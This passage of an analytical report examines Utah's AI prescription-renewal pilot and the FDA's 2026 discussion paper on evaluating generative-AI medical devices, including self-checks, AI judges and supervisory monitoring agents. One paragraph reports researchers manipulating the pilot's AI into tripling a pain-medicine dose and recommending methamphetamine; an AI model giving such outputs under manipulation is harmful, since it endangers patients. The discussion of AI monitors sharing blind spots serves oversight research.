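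Monthly sampling in the third phase would find such errors slowly, if at all. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and five were seriously wrong, a 5 percent sample would miss all five about 77 percent of the time. Over a year, the samples would probably include about three of the 60 seriously wrong renewals. Reviewers could recognize those three only if they had better information than the AI had.

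The state's volunteers could instead check a random sample of recommended renewals against the patients' full medical records, making their own decision on each case before seeing the AI's. At ten minutes per case, 1,250 cases would take ten clinicians about 21 hours each. Obtaining the records would probably take longer.

### The medical board asks for a halt

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In their letter, they complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the one being renewed. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

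The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. Doctronic's founders answered critics in a blog post, arguing that "the status quo is the biggest risk" (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*).

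The state's reply is a good reason to let the first phase continue. It doesn't address the later phases, when physicians would no longer approve each renewal and the board's objection would matter most. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

About a month before the board wrote, security researchers reported that they had tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The state answered that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. But a patient can mislead the system without any technical skill. Someone who has run out of tablets and wants more may answer "no" to the question about side effects.

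### How renewals work now

Doctors sometimes renew a drug without reassessing the patient, though the board's letter might suggest otherwise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from their own records, without the prescriber's permission. Doctronic asks about side effects, interactions and allergies at every renewal, which is more checking than some patients get now.

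The case for making renewals easier is also strong. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memo cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with not taking medicines as prescribed. A $4 renewal at midnight could help someone who would otherwise stop treatment. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum, credits the pilot with "meaningful safeguards", including the early physician review. Starting with renewals and full review is safer than letting an AI diagnose and prescribe from the start.

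However, after about three months, the state had no robust evidence of the pilot's benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Easier renewals also wouldn't fix many of the causes of the 125,000 deaths, such as the price of the drug. The state could measure the benefit by comparing how many Doctronic patients and similar patients elsewhere go without their medicines, and for how long.

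The state also acknowledges in its memo that the comparison with emergency refills has limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Doctronic handles long-term conditions, for which past test results matter most.

### Access to records and changes to the drug list

In the memo, the office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain a patient's medical record before renewing a drug. It chose a milder option, in which Doctronic recommends sharing the record or having a free telehealth visit, and asks patients who decline both to explain why. The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor and add little safety, because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

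That second argument is weak. The agreement's list includes levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, which both require blood tests for safe use. In the same memo, the office proposed requiring laboratory results on file for patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel or the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. The office's later list of contract changes includes removing flecainide and the headache drug butalbital, but it does not include the laboratory requirements.

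The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to lift a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. The JAMA Internal Medicine article reported in August that the terms still capped damages and required individual arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, but these terms may make it harder for an injured patient to benefit from that insurance.

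### The FDA stays out, and Utah expands

The FDA has not intervened. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the agency's permission. Utah's agreement waives only state rules and leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal approval it needs. Whether or not the software counts as a device, no federal reviewer has publicly assessed the evidence for it, so patients depend on the state's review. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls this approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

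In October 2026 Utah announced more clinical pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the effort, according to Bruce (2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

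The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, has stricter terms than Doctronic's original agreement. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must, across hundreds of cases, agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a mandatory stop, such as pregnancy. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Outside auditors will examine records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards.

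Doctronic's own 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the service could continue only with a new decision by the office. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available to Utah residents. With an extension, the state could add the acne pilot's terms and require checks against patients' full records before any group of medicines moves to autonomous renewal.

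## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper and the replies to it

Utah's pilot went ahead without federal review, but the FDA has begun to ask how it should evaluate such tools. Its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The agency is open to having an independent AI grade a device's answers, but the paper sets no standard of proof for a self-check. The agency also asks whether a device could go on sale with less evidence if someone monitors it more closely afterwards.

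The paper has no legal force. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes or expectations about evidence in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The paper contains 26 questions, which the public had until October 19 to answer. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

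### A grid of independence and consequence

The FDA sketches a grid for judging the risk of each device function. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, the software gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without directing any action. At the next level, it advises an action, such as going to an emergency department. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts without supervision. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

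Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Telling a patient how to adjust insulin ranks high, and so does telling someone whether chest pain needs emergency care, even though the software only gives information. An AI that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. By the same logic, an AI that renews an allergy pill would rank below one that renews a blood thinner.

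The FDA cleared UpDoc, which provides insulin advice, without a clinical trial. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI device, although UpDoc says its product uses language models. The FDA may not count UpDoc as a generative AI device because fixed rules set the dose. If so, the agency needs to clarify whether a future policy would cover such designs, since a language model may still decide which symptoms reach the rules.

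Neither axis measures how often the device is wrong or how many of its errors a self-check catches. Two heart-failure agents could sit at the same point on the grid even if one passed a wrong dose in 0.2 percent of cases and the other in 1.2 percent. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with the usual method for assessing device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. She treats independence as a stand-in for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone when there is less human oversight. That is reasonable for a first sorting of devices, but the probability also depends on the self-check's sensitivity, which only a test can establish.

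The FDA is considering whether functions for patients should rank higher than those for professionals, because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, objects in its comment that what matters is whether an output passes through adequate safeguards before it influences a decision. A tool that gathers information for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that changes a drug immediately. But a maker could use the same argument to say that its self-check is an adequate safeguard and that its device therefore belongs lower on the grid. The FDA should accept that claim only after seeing how many real errors the check misses.

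The agency would scale the evidence to the risk, but it hasn't matched any part of the grid to a particular kind of study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it's also unclear how the grid relates to device classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants objective criteria for placing a device and warns that abrupt boundaries would tempt makers to design around categories instead of reducing risk. For example, a maker might add an approval button for clinicians and call the device supervised, even if nobody has time to read what they approve. The FDA has anticipated a similar trick and would judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make the advice less directive.

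### Examining software as medicine examines doctors

Nobody can test every question that patients might ask a device that accepts free conversation. Doctors similarly qualify without having faced every case they will meet. The FDA therefore proposes a "competency-based" approach, in which a device would first take standardized tests and then show its abilities in more realistic settings.

Innolitics names three articles that the FDA cites for this idea. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a framework for licensing AI in JAMA in 2026. The others are by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026) and by Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025). In Lenz's summary, the medical model includes training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Utah's pilot already resembles supervised practice because physicians approve every renewal until the AI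 has handled enough cases. The FDA has adapted the sequence of tests but not the license, so a device would still need authorization for a stated use.

Licensing autonomous tools much as doctors are licensed has practical appeal. Regulators could restrict a new AI to a few tasks, keep it under supervision, and widen its role only after it had performed well. They could also require repeat examinations, whereas a device often gets one review and then stays on the market for years.

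However, an exam samples only a small part of what a doctor does. It is useful because people who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can usually also notice that a lab result is five months old. An AI may be able to do the first but not the second. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a related objection to the word "competency", which it thinks implies human-like or general ability. It proposes testing each device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and identifying where the device is unreliable. This approach would also suit self-checks better, because a check that works for one task may be useless for another.

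Licensing also works partly because a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients, and a board can discipline the doctor. A fault in an AI may affect every clinic that uses the same version. Penalties can't deter the AI itself, so they would have to fall on the company. The company can also replace the version that took the exam with one that has not.

### Benchmarks for caution

The first stage of testing, which the FDA calls benchmarking, involves running large numbers of prepared cases through the device outside clinical care. The agency lists ten elements that a benchmark might cover, three of which relate directly to self-checking. Each maker would use the elements that suit its device's purpose and risk.

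One is escalation, which means recognizing danger and sending the patient to a human. Testers would measure how quickly the device reacts as a patient's condition worsens and whether it reassures the patient too much. They would count needless referrals as well as missed emergencies, so a device couldn't pass by sending everyone to hospital.

If emergencies are much more common in a benchmark than in practice, a hospital relying on the benchmark would be unprepared for the number of patients sent there who don't need to go. Suppose a device sends 95 percent of emergencies to hospital, along with 10 percent of everyone else. On a benchmark of 500 emergencies and 500 ordinary cases, it sends 525 people, and about nine in ten of them need to go. In a service where one patient in 100 has an emergency, it sends 1,085 of every 10,000 patients, and about one in eleven of them needs to go.

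Another element is calibration, along with how readily the device reports uncertainty and defers to a clinician. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. But good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful self-check. A tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold could separate its wrong answers from its right ones. A regulator would also need to know whether its confidence scores are lower when it is wrong.

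The third is agentic conduct, for AI that acts through several steps. According to Innolitics, the FDA wants such a device to plan within safe limits, recognize when another program it relies on has failed, and stop for a human before doing anything irreversible. If the heart-failure agent requests a potassium value and the record system returns an error, the agent should not proceed as if the value were normal. Testers can easily simulate that failure, but they are less likely to think of the outdated result, because every program then works correctly and returns a real number.

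The FDA would benchmark "the final user-facing device", not the underlying model alone. This is sensible because a good model can perform badly with poor instructions or missing data. But as in ordinary device review, a high score for the whole device wouldn't show how good its self-check is.

The maker could measure the self-check during benchmarking by recording every output before the check acts and again afterwards. If the tool gave 300 wrong answers and the check stopped 210 of them, the check's sensitivity on that benchmark would be 70 percent. No patient would be at risk, and the extra work would be small because the testers already know the right answers. None of the ten elements includes this figure.

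### Five ways to confirm the results

Prepared cases can't show everything about a device's performance with real patients, so the FDA adds a second stage, clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigor and of exposure for patients:

| Method | What happens | What it could show about a self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored inputs from real patients, with synthetic cases where data are scarce | Errors the check missed, if the records establish the right answer |
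| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases while staff keep its outputs out of care | Missed errors and false alarms among current patients |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Whether it notices a symptom that someone mentions only vaguely |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge real cases, blinded or unblinded | Missed errors, if the cases include outputs that the check released |
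| Prospective study | Patients use the device, sometimes after random assignment | What happens to patients, including those whose results the check withheld |

The FDA says clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". For a tool that sorts stored images, a retrospective test may be enough. A device that talks with patients is harder to test retrospectively, because it may ask a question that nobody asked the patient at the time. An actor playing the patient can answer it, but actors follow a script and may describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do.

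Shadow deployment is probably the best of the five for measuring a self-check's sensitivity, because clinicians can examine both the held and the released outputs before either could harm anyone. It can't show how staff would cope with the cases passed to them, so an autonomous tool would usually need a prospective study as well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow results would be sufficient. Such examples would be useful, because without them each maker has to guess and has an obvious incentive to underestimate the evidence needed.

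Another problem is what to compare the device with when a question has no single correct answer. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". A patient might ask why a device should only have to match the median clinician. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this standard would fit with legal liability for harm.

The average clinician would be an especially weak standard for a self-check that replaces a clinician's review. In the experiment described earlier, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in messages drafted by AI. If the FDA required a check to match them, one that missed 60 percent of errors could pass. A better standard would limit how many of the released outputs can be wrong, based on how much harm each kind of error can do.

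Lenz identifies a more basic gap, which is that the agency doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Makers normally derive their passing scores from requirements that state what the device is supposed to do. She also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. For a self-check, a maker could start from a requirement such as "no more than one released dose in 2,000 is seriously wrong". That would determine both the passing score and the number of cases to test.

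### When the examiner is also an AI

Many of these tests need someone to decide whether an answer was right. The FDA wants makers to set their methods and passing scores beforehand, and to use scoring criteria that come from clinical guidelines or that experts have validated. It also wants the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the device's maker and the company that developed the underlying model. Innolitics quotes the agency as saying that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model).

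The new principle is more specific than the FDA's guidance on change plans, where the agency asks makers whether any part of the reference standard is automated. A maker that built a device on one company's model couldn't use a judge from the same company. But models from different companies can still share blind spots, so a maker could meet the FDA's condition and still have a judge that misses most of the device's errors.

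Under another proposal in the paper, model developers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on a model's design, training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their submissions. If the agency held files on both the device's model and the judge's, it could look for overlap in their training data, which might help to expose shared weaknesses. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Clinicians' labels are better evidence in any case, because they show directly which errors the judge missed.

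Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review, and building AI judges is part of its business. Since 2024, it has asked the agency to accept such judges. It argues that clinicians could label 1,000 of 10,000 reports to train a judge that would then grade the rest. This could save a lot of time, but the reports used to train the judge can't also show how well it works.

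Suppose clinicians label a new random sample of 1,000 reports, of which 20 contain an error, and the judge catches 18. Its true sensitivity could be from 68 to 99 percent. If the judge then finds 162 errors in another 9,000 reports with no false alarms, the true number of errors in those 9,000 reports is between about 164 and 237, or 1.8 to 2.6 percent. The clinicians' 1,000 reports alone would have given an error rate of 1.2 to 3.1 percent. The judge therefore narrows the estimate, provided the clinicians' sample is random and the device and its patients stay the same.

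Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the judge's grades and that a second AI model also check the judge. The auditors would expect to accept more than 95 percent of the grades. But high agreement can hide errors the judge missed, so the auditors should also report what share of the errors it caught.

In July 2026 Innolitics published its own test, in which AI models answered 1,200 questions about device regulation and three AI judges graded them by majority vote. The firm compares this with the evaluation that the FDA proposes. But it drew the answer key from its own consulting work, so a model whose answers matched the firm's opinions would score well. The FDA's principles are meant to prevent whoever writes a test from having that much influence over the result.

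### Who should run the tests

The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could support benchmarking, maintain test datasets, carry out parts of an assessment or serve as expert adjudicators, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These roles differ in how independent they make the assessment. The maker could still run the test many times and submit the best result if outsiders only maintain the dataset, or choose easy cases if they only judge the answers. A laboratory that held the cases, ran the test and reported every attempt would leave the maker much less room to influence the result.

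Device makers have resisted outside laboratories before. In January 2025, after an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI, their trade association AdvaMed argued that such laboratories might duplicate the agency's work and might not understand context well enough to evaluate AI products accurately (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The worry about context is fair, because a laboratory that doesn't know a clinic takes three days to process a blood test may misjudge an agent that waits for the result. But a laboratory that ran its own tests would not duplicate the FDA's work, because the agency ordinarily reviews tests that makers have run.

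The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help the FDA develop the evaluation methods. Companies know a lot about how their products fail, so their advice would make the tests more realistic. But they shouldn't see the test cases, because they could then tune their products to pass them.

Innolitics would welcome a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across devices, whereas today each maker brings its own test. A common exam would be most informative about self-checks if every maker had to report the same figures, including the passed-error rate and the share of outputs withheld. The exam would become less useful the more it was used, and the FDA recognizes that models may already have seen public test questions during training.

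Groups representing hospitals and doctors have focused on asking the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A family doctor can't investigate why a language model recorded the wrong symptom, but the company best equipped to evaluate a device also has the most to gain from a good result. The FDA could make the developer pay for the evaluation and answer for any harm, while having someone else run the decisive tests.

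Radiologists have asked for more testing at each hospital. In its January 2025 comments, the American College of Radiology wanted site-specific validation, comparisons between sites and standard testing protocols. Responding to a later FDA request about AI devices in use, the college stressed local acceptance testing, in which a hospital tries the device on its own cases before relying on it. This would catch problems that a national laboratory can't detect, such as those caused by an unusual X-ray machine. It would also strain small hospitals, many of which lack the staff for it. The college also has an interest in such testing, because it runs registries and monitoring programs that hospitals could use for this work.

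The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Almost everyone in the debate could agree to that, but they disagree about who should decide that a risk is low and whose test results that decision should be based on.

### AI supervisors and other kinds of monitoring

The same question of independence arises after a device goes on sale. The FDA mentions three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the original benchmark at intervals, independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and software could check for drift, a gradual change in the device's patients, data or performance.

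Each would catch different problems. Repeating the benchmark can reveal a change in the underlying model, but because the test set is fixed, it can't reveal the arrival of a new kind of patient. A drift monitor may detect the new patients, but it can't show whether the device treats them correctly. The clinicians' review can show this, though slowly if errors are rare.

The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. They could read every conversation, while clinicians would see perhaps one in 100. ADVOCATE is already funding such a supervisor, which can also block an action before it reaches the patient. A supervisor used only for monitoring would be less dangerous if it failed, because it wouldn't be the last safeguard. But if it missed the same errors as the agent, its reports could be falsely reassuring for months, and a regulator might respond by reducing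 the human review that could have exposed those errors.

In 2024 Innolitics proposed to the FDA's advisers that one AI model create synthetic test data for each hospital and another supply the right answers. Software would compare those answers with the device's outputs every night. This would be a quick way to notice that a supplier had altered its model, but it would be much weaker as evidence of safety because AI would generate both the test data and the answers. For example, if no synthetic patient blamed her shakiness on coffee, the device could pass every night and still fail when a real patient did.

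The FDA also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share responsibility for monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects the agency to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates." If she is right, the clinicians who review the sample become even more important, and the company shouldn't choose which outputs they see.

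### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The most contested question in the paper is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if it can rely more on monitoring after sale.

Innolitics has campaigned for this exchange since 2024 and makes the fullest case for it. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and may bankrupt a small company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring continues as the device and its patients change, and it can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics argues that the FDA would therefore get more evidence in total, while companies, including the firm's own clients, would spend less before they could sell anything.

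Much of this argument is sound. No trial could have predicted every patient who will talk to an AI about insulin, and a device that changes every few months needs repeated testing. Delay can also hurt patients who would have benefited. But the assumption that early and late evidence are interchangeable is wrong, because they differ in how many patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

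Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 actions, ten times the rate a regulator would accept. If clinicians review 300 of its actions in shadow deployment, they should find about three serious errors, and nobody is harmed. Now suppose the agent goes on sale and takes 10,000 actions a month, of which clinicians review a random 100. They need three months to review 300 actions and learn what the same amount of work would have shown in shadow deployment. By then the agent has taken 30,000 actions, and about 300 serious errors have reached patients.

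The harm from waiting depends on how the FDA writes the conditions. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 actions a month, they would finish the first 300 in about nine days, after about 30 serious errors. The agency could also cap the number of patients or require a clinician's approval until reviewers had finished a first sample. These limits would make monitoring after sale more like a careful trial. Without them, a company whose device sells badly might have little money for the monitoring that justified its authorization.

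FDA guidance allows similar trade-offs. In 2019 the agency issued guidance on when it could accept more uncertainty in premarket approvals in return for controls after sale, according to the Federal Register. Its examples were devices for small groups of patients and "breakthrough" devices, a status for promising products that address serious conditions. The agency has since given that status to a handful of generative AI tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. Lenz points to other guidance that allows remaining questions about effectiveness to be answered with data gathered after sale. In her experience, though, the FDA has been reluctant to accept such trade-offs. In 2015 it also declined to rely on monitoring and standard tests for defibrillators.

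Lenz adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. This matters because the FDA would be giving up some evidence before authorization, when it has the most influence and companies have a strong reason to produce a study. Once hospitals depend on the device, the agency must be able to enforce the monitoring and stop sales if the results are bad.

Device makers have not fully supported the exchange of less testing before sale for more monitoring afterward. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements in its earlier comments to the FDA. A company can't consistently ask for this exchange and also resist any firm duty to monitor. AdvaMed could reasonably reply that monitoring should vary with risk, but an autonomous tool with little evidence before sale would then need the most monitoring.

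People outside the industry have welcomed monitoring for a different reason. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that the standards are looser than they should be. She holds vendors responsible for keeping their products working well and says this is "not always happening." Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. Neither position implies support for the exchange, because someone can want more monitoring and still want as much testing before sale as the FDA requires today.

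### A pilot without prior authorization

The FDA is already trying a version of the exchange in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Participating companies collect data from real patients without having to obtain authorization first. MedTech Dive reports that the pilot includes generative AI devices. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

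Such a pilot can show what a benchmark can't, such as whether people keep using the therapy and get better. Its value as evidence for a self-check depends on which data the companies collect. Suppose a voice agent handles 10,000 calls, and in 50 of them the caller hints at suicidal thoughts. The agent recognizes 40 and passes them to a person. If clinicians review only those 40 calls, they will find that the agent was right every time and won't learn about the ten it missed.

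A random sample would help less than usual because the missed calls are so rare. Reviewers who checked 500 random unflagged calls would most likely find none of the ten. They would find more by concentrating on callers at higher risk. If eight of the ten missed calls came from the 1,000 callers with the worst depression scores, a random 500 from that group would include about four. The company should still add a smaller sample from everyone else, since the agent may also fail with people whose scores look reassuring.

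Patients in a pilot should also know that no regulator has yet authorized the tool, and someone outside the company should see the results as they arrive. Otherwise a company could use a pilot to sell its product for years while the evidence remains incomplete. The strongest pilot design would set in advance how many missed emergencies would end a company's exemption.

### Policy by precedent

Formal rules may be far off. Covington notes that many companies had expected draft guidance in 2026. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It authorized the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law.

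Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are concentrating on tools that avoid device regulation until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that without leadership from the FDA, companies will face a patchwork of different rules. Utah's pilot is an early example of those differing rules.

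The ADVOCATE teams may be among the first to test the FDA's new thinking, since their heart-failure agents are due for submission by about September 2028. If guidance hasn't appeared by then, the agency will have to decide who may judge these agents' doses and how many missed errors are too many. It could write the answers into the special controls for the new device type.
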